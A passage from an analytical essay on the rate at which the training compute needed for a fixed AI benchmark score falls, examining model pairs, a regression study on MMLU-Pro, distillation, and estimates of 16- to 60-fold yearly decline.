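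The division is correct, but the fall in training compute was much smaller. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, and Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion:

PaLM: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Phi-3-mini: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

PaLM used 34 times as much training compute as Phi-3-mini, but Phi-3-mini was trained on over four times as much data. Phi-3-mini had about 870 training tokens per parameter, compared with 1.4 for PaLM. Stanford HAI takes the rise of small models as a sign that developers can achieve more "with less data", which this comparison does not support.

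Chinchilla is also a better starting point than PaLM for a comparison with Phi-3-mini, which scored 68.8%. Hoffmann and colleagues published Chinchilla's score of 67.5% in March 2022, shortly before PaLM appeared, and Chinchilla was about an eighth of PaLM's size.

| Compared with Phi-3-mini | Fall in parameters | Fall in training compute | Catch-up rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (April 2022) | 142-fold | 34-fold | 5.6-fold |
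| Chinchilla (March 2022) | 18-fold | 7.8-fold | 2.7-fold |

Treating the 142-fold fall in size as a fall in compute would give a catch-up rate of 11-fold a year, about four times the rate measured from Chinchilla. Much of the difference arises because PaLM was trained on far too little data for its size and so used its compute inefficiently.

Even the 7.8-fold figure leaves out some of the compute behind Phi-3-mini. Microsoft used language models to filter its web data and write part of the training text, and the 6ND estimate excludes the compute used to train and run those models.

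## Pairs of models with equal scores and very different training compute

PaLM and Phi-3-mini passed the same MMLU threshold with a 34-fold difference in training compute. Some newer pairs differ even more, and were released months apart instead of years. The data table behind Epoch AI's May 2026 study lists release dates and ECI scores for many models, and training compute for many of those, so readers can search it for models that match another model's score with less training compute.

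The largest ratios in training compute are around 100-fold. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the compute, and it came out five weeks earlier. But such a ratio is weak evidence of how fast the compute needed for a given score is falling, because companies differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. Most of the compute figures for closed models are also rough guesses.

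### The pairs

In the table below, a model counts as matching a larger one if its ECI point estimate is at least as high and its estimated training compute is lower. The brackets give the ECI, the compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's confidence label. The last column gives the catch-up rate that each pair would imply on its own.

| Larger model | Model that matches it | Lag, months | Compute ratio | Implied rate per year |
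|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.0; 21, Likely) | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 (129.4; 7.8, Confident) | 18.2 | 2.7 | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-4 | Phi-4, December 2024 (131.2; 0.93, Confident) | 21.0 | 23 | 5.9-fold |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133.1; 3.3, Confident) | 21.5 | 6.4 | 2.8-fold |
| GPT-4 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 (131.1; 2.3, Confident) | 24.0 | 9.1 | 3.0-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0; 27, Speculative) | Phi-4 | 5.7 | 29 | 1,100-fold |
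| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (129.1; 38, Confident) | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 | 4.9 | 21,000-fold |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 (137.7; 380, Likely) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (139.9; 3.5, Confident) | −1.2 | 109 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (142.0; 33, Likely) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2; 4.0, Confident) | 3.1 | 8.3 | 4,000-fold |
| Grok 4, July 2025 (147.4; 500, Speculative) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0; 66, Speculative) | 1.0 | 7.6 | 120 billion-fold |
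| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148.2; 5.8, Likely) | 6.6 | 86 | 3,200-fold |

Among models with compute estimates, Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the first to match GPT-4 with less training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which scored 127.0 in July 2024, is probably an earlier match, but Epoch AI has no compute figure for it. Microsoft's Phi-4 matched GPT-4 with the least training compute. It came out two weeks before DeepSeek-V3 and used less than a third as much compute as that model.

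Only two of the larger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, led the index when they came out. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were behind o1, and xAI's Grok 4 was slightly behind OpenAI's o3-pro. Epoch AI's table has no compute figures for o1, o3-pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the table can't be used to calculate compute ratios for most of the models that set the records.

GPT-5 did lead the index, and it has a training compute estimate, although one rated Speculative. Kimi K2.6 passed its score 8.4 months later but has no compute estimate. If Kimi K2.6 took about as much compute as Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 would have used 11 times as much, and the compute needed to reach the same score would have fallen 32-fold a year.

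### Why a pair does not give a rate

The implied rates of compute reduction range from 1.9-fold to 120 billion-fold a year. Qwen2.5-72B gives a rate of 1.9-fold when compared with GPT-4, because it came out long after GPT-4 and saved little compute. The rate rises to 21,000-fold when the comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 3 points higher than GPT-4 and came out only 58 days before Qwen2.5-72B. Poor compute data can't explain the higher rate, since Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B Confident.

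Converting a compute ratio into a yearly rate makes sense only if the larger model was about the cheapest way to reach its score when it came out, so that the whole ratio is due to progress since then. Usually it wasn't. Suppose that the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, and that the larger model used S times more compute than the best methods of its day required. For a lag of t months,

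implied rate = r × S^(12/t)

If S is 8, the implied rate is 2.8 times too high when the lag is two years and 4,096 times too high when it is three months. For GPT-4.5 the lag is negative, so the formula gives a rate below 1, which would mean the compute needed had gone up.

An S of 8 is realistic. Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024, and DeepSeek-V2, which came out 19 days later, scored 1.8 points higher with about an eighth of the compute. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, released in September 2023, used a fifteenth of the compute of Falcon-180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates released three weeks earlier, and scored 1.3 points higher. All four compute estimates are rated Confident. Differences in compute of about 10-fold between developers were therefore normal at a single point in time, and a ratio of that size needn't reflect any progress.

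Choosing pairs for their large compute ratios makes this worse, because it favours the least efficient large models. Grok 4, for example, is in the table partly because its estimated compute is so high.

The GPT-4 pairs have the opposite problem, because the matching models scored 3 to 7 points higher than GPT-4. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 give a rough idea of how much compute those extra points take. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion one, compute rises 32-fold and the ECI rises 13.5 points, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. By that measure, a smaller DeepSeek-V3 could have reached GPT-4's score with about a sixth of the compute DeepSeek used, and the implied rate would be about 8-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold.

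### Inefficient leaders and reasoning training

GPT-4.5 came out three days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used an estimated 11 times as much training compute, and scored 4.3 points lower. Most of the 109-fold compute ratio between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 was therefore already present between models that two US companies released in the same week. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size, which fits the table. GPT-5 came out within a month of Grok 4 and scored higher, apparently with much less compute.

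Part of the GPT-4.5 ratio comes from reasoning training, which DeepSeek-R1 had and GPT-4.5 didn't. This training takes little compute compared with its effect on scores. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and the ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.9 while Epoch AI's estimate of training compute rose by only 6%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B of July 2025 has a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. Both have the same listed compute, but the reasoning version scores 6.7 points higher. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of that size would otherwise require about 5.6 times as much training compute.

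Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, though. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, only four and a half months after GPT-4.5 and before the company's "Thinking" version. It scored 140.6 with less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute. In the pairs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4, both models were trained to reason, so a difference in reasoning training explains even less.

### How uncertain the scores and compute figures are

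The 90% interval for GPT-4's ECI is 121.5 to 134.0. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 has the same listed compute as the March version but scores only 121.8. An error of 4 points corresponds to a factor of about 3 in compute at the average rate at which ECI rises with compute across the Llama 3.1 models, and nearly 6 at the lower rate between the two larger models.

Small differences in score can also decide which model counts as the match. DeepSeek-V2 is 1.5 points below the March version of GPT-4, so it isn't in the table, but Epoch AI's October 2025 study used a looser rule and counted it as having caught up. DeepSeek-V2 came 14 months after GPT-4 and used 21 times less training compute, which is a 14-fold reduction a year. The strict rule matches GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-72B instead, which gives a 1.9-fold reduction a year. Similarly, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B came within 1.6 points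 of Grok 4 after 16 days, with about a hundredth of the compute.

The compute figures are usually the larger source of error. Epoch AI's three labels allow for errors of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, which gives the ratios these 90% ranges if the errors are independent. (The May table labels GPT-4 Likely, not Speculative as in the documentation.)

| Pair | Estimated ratio | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
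| GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B | 2.7 | 0.2 to 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B | 4.9 | 1.0 to 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 8.3 | 0.6 to 110 |
| Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 1.4 to 5,400 |
| GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 (January) | 109 | 8.5 to 1,400 |

Qwen2.5-72B may have taken at least as much compute to train as GPT-4. The GPT-4.5 pair is the only one in this table whose compute ratio is almost certainly large.

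Some compute estimates depend on guesses about how the company built the model. In a footnote, Epoch AI estimates o1's training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and spent little compute on the reasoning training. That would be about ten times DeepSeek-R1's compute. But GPT-4o's compute is so uncertain that the May table has no figure for it. R1 also scored 3 points below o1, so the two are not a strict match.

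### Models just below 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 9.7 × 10^24, both below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K2.5 scores higher on the ECI than Grok 4, whose estimated training compute is 50 times the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no ECI score in the May table.

Both estimates are labelled Likely, which leaves a lot of room for error. If the error is roughly normal on a log scale, the chance that the true figure is above the threshold is about one in three for Kimi K2.5 and close to one in two for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An extra 3% of compute would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro above the threshold, so its position could depend on whether the total includes a single training stage after the first.

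Newer open-weight models may exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. If Kimi K3 used the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3, it would pass the threshold after about 11 trillion training tokens, fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion. A sparser design could train on more tokens before reaching that threshold, but Kimi K3 probably took considerably more compute to train than its predecessors. If so, some of the recent catching up by open-weight models came from larger training runs.

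### What DeepSeek-R1's compute figure includes

DeepSeek-R1 is one of the better documented models in the table. Almost all of its training compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, went into pre-training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Ege Erdil, estimates the compute for the first phase of this training from its parts:

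- about 8,000 training steps
- 1,024 questions per step, with 64 answers to each
- an average of 4,000 tokens per answer
- 37 billion active parameters
- 8 operations per parameter for each token, half to generate the answer and half to learn from it

The first three items multiply to about 2.1 trillion tokens, and the total comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating text normally takes 2 operations per parameter per token, but Erdil used 4 because DeepSeek's attention mechanism needs a lot of compute on long texts. He assumed the same numbers of questions and answers as in DeepSeek's earlier work. If DeepSeek used 512 questions per step, the estimate is double what it should be. A second phase of reinforcement learning might have used as much compute again. The final fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples, used a negligible amount.

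GPU-hours published later suggest Erdil's estimate was too high. According to *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of DeepSeek's work, the first phase took 101,000 GPU-hours and everything after pre-training took 147,000. At the speed the same type of chip reached in pre-training, 101,000 hours is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of his estimate. Reinforcement learning usually runs at lower utilisation, so even this figure may be too high. The full 147,000 hours would add about 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP to DeepSeek-V3's total, which gives the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in Epoch AI's table.

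DeepSeek-R1's compute figure is probably accurate for the successful training runs, but creating such a model from scratch would take more compute.

### Experiments and failed runs

Companies run many experiments before a final training run, and some of their large runs fail. Epoch AI states its finding in the title of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it compared reported compute spending with the estimated cost of the models they released about a quarter later. The conversion from FLOP to dollars is rough because it assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35%, so the estimated cost of a given run can vary almost fivefold.

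MiniMax and Z.ai are followers, yet Ho reports that both spent much more on experiments than on final runs. Being able to copy others evidently doesn't remove the need for experiments. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* similarly notes that DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost was about $5.5 million, but the full cost of developing it was much higher.

Leaving out experiments doesn't necessarily distort the compute ratio, since the leader's figure leaves them out too. If both companies use three times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, the ratio stays the same. But leaving them out understates the total compute a newcomer needs. A company with only enough compute for one run of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP couldn't count on producing DeepSeek-R1 unless it already had a working training recipe.

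### Compute used to run the model

Reasoning models also need more compute each time they answer. DeepSeek's model was writing about 8,000 tokens per answer by the end of the first phase of reinforcement learning. Writing 8,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much compute as writing 800, and the training figure doesn't include the compute used to answer.

The May table lists one ECI per model, regardless of reasoning setting, so two models can have equal scores while one uses far more compute per answer. Prices are a poor measure of this difference in compute. When DeepSeek-R1 was released, it cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, but Erdil attributes most of the gap to OpenAI's larger profit margin.

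A lab with just enough hardware to train a reasoning model that matches the score of one trained with far more compute may still be unable to serve it to many users or run thousands of copies at once.

### How much compute distillation saves

A follower can also save compute through distillation. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests a figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would make 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into smaller models. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

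Neither the accusation nor a comparison of writing styles, which Ho also mentions, establishes how much Claude's outputs improved the three companies' models. Some models share unusual words and phrases, which might mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have been trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

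There is better evidence on what distillation can save, though it is patchy. Ho looked at three examples:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reaching a given score took several times less pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude less on MATH.
- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training pipeline, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound on its contribution.
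- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although on some benchmarks the gap is much wider.

Ho concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but doubts that the factor is as high as ten. If that is right, distillation can't explain the ratios of around 100 in the table unless the models trained with more compute also used it very inefficiently.

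The savings also depend on the ability being measured. The smallest of the distilled Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters, came much closer to R1 on MATH (83.9% compared with 97.3%) than on GPQA Diamond (33.8% compared with 71.5%).

Lambert argues in the newsletter Interconnects that the focus on distillation is too narrow, because followers keep changing the methods they use to stay close to the leading labs. For example, the leading US labs pay very large sums for new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks for reinforcement learning), and followers buy them later at a steep discount. Compute figures don't include this saving.

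### Whether the teacher's compute should count

Counting the compute used to train the teacher, R1, doubles the total for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B and triples it for the 14-billion-parameter version. Epoch AI puts the pre-training of Qwen2.5-32B at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and training R1 took another 3.5 × 10^24. Training the 32B model for one pass over R1's 4 billion tokens of output adds about 8 × 10^20, or 0.02%, and generating those tokens took a similar amount.

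The argument for leaving out the teacher's training compute is that it has already been used. A follower needs only the teacher's outputs, and any number of followers can use the same teacher. Adding the teacher's full training compute to each follower's total would count the same training run many times. Ho's essay leaves out the teacher's compute when it treats distillation as a way for companies with little compute to use it more efficiently.

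The case for counting the teacher's compute is that the follower couldn't have got the same result without the teacher. Leaving that compute out makes it look as if better methods reduced the compute needed to create an ability, when some of the ability was copied from the teacher.

An estimate of how long an ability stays out of reach of developers with little compute should exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, as long as those developers can get its outputs, but include the small amount used to generate those outputs. A lag measured this way holds only while leading companies keep selling access to their best models. If they kept those models to themselves or to selected customers, which Ho considers possible, followers would have to do more of the work with their own compute, and lags would be longer than in the past.

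## The least compute needed for a fixed MMLU-Pro score, 2022 to 2025

Comparing two models gives an unreliable estimate of how quickly the required compute changes, because either model may be unusually efficient or inefficient. A regression over hundreds of models averages out much of this variation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran one on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

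Researchers found that the average model needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score by the end of the period, a drop of about 3.5-fold a year. The smallest amount of compute that any model had needed for a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The 50-fold figure depends on a model that Nvidia cut down from a much larger one, and the 8,000-fold figure is probably not a guide to what anyone could train from scratch.

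### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), it has ten answer options per question instead of MMLU's four and more questions that need step-by-step reasoning. Mertens and colleagues used normalised scores, on which 0% is the level of random guessing and 100% is a perfect score. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the normalised score as a fraction, and the left side is its log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where extra compute changes the raw score slowly. On the right, a is a constant and the other terms are:

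- C is training compute, and b is the rise in log-odds from ten times more of it.
- δ depends only on the release period, so it captures progress that the whole field shares.
- ν depends on the developer. It captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute and date predict, such as private methods, better data or a stronger model to distil from. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
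- ε is whatever remains for the individual model, including fine-tuning, specialisation and errors in the data.

The estimate of b is 0.79. A model that scores 30% would therefore be expected to score about 49% with ten times the compute.

The three release periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Models from the last period have log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first with the same compute and the same developer. To turn this into a compute factor, divide it by b, which gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have had the same effect, and then raise 10 to that power:

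10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877 = 7.5

The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, which works out to about 3.5-fold a year, or a halving of the compute needed every 6.7 months. This is our calculation, as the study gives no yearly rate. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, shared progress reduced the compute needed 11-fold, or 4.4-fold a year by the same calculation. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

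Both rates are lower than Ho and colleagues' estimates of 6-fold and 9-fold a year, though well within their very wide ranges. They are lower partly because δ excludes any gain specific to one developer.

### How firm the 7.5-fold figure is

The standard error of the period effect is 0.128, which alone gives a 95% range of roughly 3.6-fold to 16-fold. The error in b widens this range further.

The timing is also odd. The middle period has an effect of 0.702, slightly above the last one, so by these estimates all of the shared progress came between the first period and the second. A steady 3.5-fold a year is a poor description of that. The timing does make one explanation unlikely, however. MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024, at the very end of the middle period, so developers can't have produced the average gain by tuning their models to it. (They could have tuned them to the original MMLU.)

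The result depends heavily on which models are included. The study also fits the equation to only the models from ten major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and then to the smaller and larger halves of those models, split by training compute. The last two columns below are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Models | Number | b | Period effect | Compute factor | Rate per year |
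|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 | 3.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 (not significant) | 2.2 | 1.6-fold |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.7 | 1.4-fold |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 | 11-fold |

The 51-fold figure is so high mainly because b is so low in that half of the sample. Errors in the compute figures could have lowered b. If some are too high and others too low, compute predicts scores less well and the regression fits a flatter line. Every compute factor then comes out too large, because each is 10 to the power of an effect divided by b. In the full sample, a b of 1.0 instead of 0.79 would turn the 7.5-fold figure into 4.9-fold.

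There are certainly errors of this kind. For 49 models, including leading closed ones, the parameter and token counts come from the website LifeArchitect.AI and are described in the paper as estimates. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's figure. An appendix table lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8, about 18 times too high, which is the error that comes from counting all its parameters instead of only the active ones.

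Most of the data come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested open-weight models under identical conditions. 770 of the leaderboard's entries are built on 211 base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. A fine-tuned model is normally assigned its base model's token count. When a small developer switches from fine-tuning an old Llama model to fine-tuning a newer one, the gain may therefore count as shared progress, even though Meta did most of the work.

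To check robustness, Mertens and colleagues refitted the equation with other curves in place of the log-odds, with quarterly periods, and with a smooth time trend. The main results barely changed. They also tested whether b rose over time, as it would if newer methods helped most at large scale. The estimates suggested that it did but weren't statistically significant. All these checks use the same compute data, so they can't reveal errors in it.

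The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no data on the compute they use when answering. Reasoning training raises scores a lot for little extra training compute, so the study's rate is probably too low for the period since late 2024.

### Differences between developers and within them

The developer effects convert to compute factors in the same way. Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters probably explains part of DeepSeek's low estimate.

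The two leaders relied on compute that 6ND leaves out. Microsoft used other language models to filter and write training text for Phi-3-mini, and Nvidia distilled small models from a larger one. The developer effect by definition includes the benefit of a teacher model, so a high factor doesn't show that a company can create an ability with less total compute.

The developer effect also varies with model size. Nvidia has no coefficient in the regressions on major developers, evidently because it is the baseline. When models of all sizes are included, Nvidia does better than every other major developer, but among the models with more compute it does worse than all of them, by 2.0 to 2.8 in log-odds. A company's average can depend on a few unusual models.

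Models from the same company also differ widely in compute efficiency. After the regression controls for compute, period and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. That is roughly the difference between scoring 30% and 60%. On MATH Level 5, the gap is 186-fold.

Differences in pretraining methods explain only part of this spread. In Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B scores 19.67 on GPQA and the version trained to follow instructions scores 4.92. Both have nearly the same training compute.

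### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This range comes from their regression, in which compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model of the last.

The share of a model's total performance attributed to each factor depends on the baseline level of compute, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. Their log-odds differ by 2.5. Compute adds 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's relative inefficiency subtracts 1.3.

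Llama 2 70B is a strange choice to represent the frontier of 2023. GPT-4 came out in March of that year and was much stronger, so it must be missing from the first period's data. Leaving it out makes compute at the frontier appear to grow 5,000-fold, whereas Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took only about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4. With the study's own b, an 18-fold increase adds 1.0 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. Compute would then account for about 60% of the combined gain, which makes the case that it explains nearly everything much weaker.

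### The 50-fold fall among major developers

Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute needed to reach a normalised score of 15%. They chose that score because a model had already passed it in January 2023, which gave them a long period to study. Among major developers, the series starts with Google's Flan-UL2 at 10^23.1 FLOP and ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Minitron 4B also scores slightly higher, at 18.0% compared with 16.6%.

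The regression attributes a 7.5-fold gain to shared progress and a further gain of about 10-fold to Nvidia's developer effect being higher than Google's. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 75-fold, which accounts for both the 50-fold reduction in compute and the higher score. Compute fell by much more than 7.5-fold mainly because the record passed from Google to Nvidia, which the regression estimates to be more efficient.

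*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia made Minitron 4B from Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15.6 billion parameters. The researchers measured how strongly each part of the network responded to sample texts, removed the least important parts, and retrained the rest on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original model's predictions. The 10^21.4 FLOP figure covers only this retraining.

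Nvidia had trained the teacher model, Nemotron-4 15B, on 8 trillion tokens. By 6ND, that took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, six times as much as Flan-UL2. Minitron 4B therefore took more compute to create than Flan-UL2, unless the teacher's compute is left out because Nvidia had already trained it for other reasons.

An experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues shows how much the small model owed to its teacher. They compared several ways of making a 4-billion-parameter model with equal compute and tested the results on the original MMLU, where guessing gives 25%:

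| Method | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 24.4% |
| Pruning, then ordinary training | 24.6% |
| Pruning, then distillation | 37.8% |
| Pruning in two stages, then distillation | 42.5% |

Without distillation, the models did no better than chance at this level of compute.

Even if the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, it should include the compute used to run it. At 2 operations per parameter per token, running Nemotron-4 15B over 94 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than training the student. Counting this would reduce the 50-fold figure to about 24-fold. Pruning also requires the teacher's parameters, so a follower can use this method only with an open-weight model.

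If the series runs from January 2023 to July 2024, when Nvidia published the method, a 50-fold reduction is about 14-fold a year, and a 24-fold reduction is about 8-fold a year. A well-informed follower may achieve a rate closer to these than to the 3.5-fold average, because it can copy the best methods available. But both rates are based on two models and one very low score.

### Why a minimum falls faster than an average

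The 7.5-fold figure is the average improvement at equal compute, after the regression controls for differences between developers. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold figures instead track the model that needed the least training compute to exceed a fixed score, chosen from 122 models in one case and from all 809 in the other. That model is an extreme case, and adding more models makes it more extreme.

The 41-fold spread shows how strong this effect can be. If efficiency followed a bell curve on a log scale with that spread, and methods never improved, the most efficient of 10 models would typically be about 9 times as efficient as the average. The best of 100 would be about 38 times as efficient, and the best of 800 about 100 times. One lucky or unusual model also lowers the record permanently, because less efficient models released later leave it unchanged.

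Few models existed at the start of the study's window, but there were hundreds by the end. If the first record was the best of 10 models and the last was the best of 800, choosing from the larger pool would by itself lower the compute needed about 11-fold. Combined with the average 7.5-fold gain, that makes about 80-fold. The 8,000-fold figure is 100 times larger still, even though small developers are on average the least efficient group in the study. It therefore probably depends on one or a few extreme models.

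### What could produce an 8,000-fold fall

Mertens and colleagues mention the 8,000-fold reduction as an unreported result and don't name the model behind it. They attribute such reductions to shared advances, developers' own techniques and innovations in particular models.

If the starting point is again Flan-UL2, the final model took about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A gaming card sustaining 10^14 operations a second could do that in about two days. Muralidharan and colleagues' longest run from scratch, on 400 billion tokens, took about 600 times as much compute and reached only 26.2% on the original MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Better training data could have improved that result, but closing a gap of this size on a harder test would be remarkable.

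A more ordinary explanation is that the model got its ability from a larger one, as Minitron 4B did. Small developers often build models this way. Hugging Face describes some of the leaderboard's models as the product of more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging (combining the parameters of several existing models). If the data count only the tokens from such a model's last step, 6ND gives a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. Undercounting an ordinary model's tokens would have the same effect, and the minimum among 809 models is likely to be one with a large error of this kind.

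Developers could also have tuned small models released after June 2024 to MMLU-Pro itself, which would have helped those models reach the score with less compute. A model trained on leaked questions would look more compute-efficient than it is. Hugging Face had replaced the older tests on its leaderboard partly because some newer models showed signs of having trained on them.

A normalised score of 15% is low. It equals a raw score of 23.5%, and a model that could rule out six wrong options out of ten and guessed among the rest would get 25%. The true guessing level is also slightly above the 10% that the normalisation assumes. The Hugging Face user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have only three to nine options, which puts the guessing level between 10% and 14%.

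Lucky guessing can't explain the result, though. The test has 12,032 questions, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), so the sampling error at this score is about 0.4 percentage points. A model that scores 23.5% has learned something, but far less than GPT-4.5, which had a normalised score of 84.6%.

Mertens and colleagues cite the falls of up to 8,000-fold in the compute needed and warn that models trained with less compute could make misuse easier, though not necessarily with the most advanced technology. They may be right, but these falls are weak evidence for the warning because they are for a score close to random guessing. The abilities that matter for misuse are likely to be much harder to reach with little compute.

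## The estimate that required compute falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year

Mertens and colleagues' rate of about 3.5-fold a year is an average over hundreds of models, but a follower can copy the most efficient ones. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach a given score had fallen, using a dozen score levels. MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Scher works on its Technical Governance Team. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would halve every two to three months.

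The 16-fold estimate is much better supported than the 60-fold one, which depends heavily on a single score level. Both probably include gains that have little to do with reducing training compute. Still, the most commonly quoted rate, 3-fold a year, looks too slow for catch-up in this period.

### From two databases to a yearly rate

Scher matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. The main analysis uses only models whose compute estimate Epoch AI labels Confident or Likely. For each score level from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, Scher took the models that scored at or above the level and fitted a line to those that used less compute than any earlier one. The slope is the number of orders of magnitude by which required compute falls each year, so a slope of 1 means a tenfold fall.

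| Score level | Models at or above it | Models on the frontier | Period | Orders of magnitude a year | Rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 8.6-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 210-fold | 9 |
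| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 26-fold | 8 |
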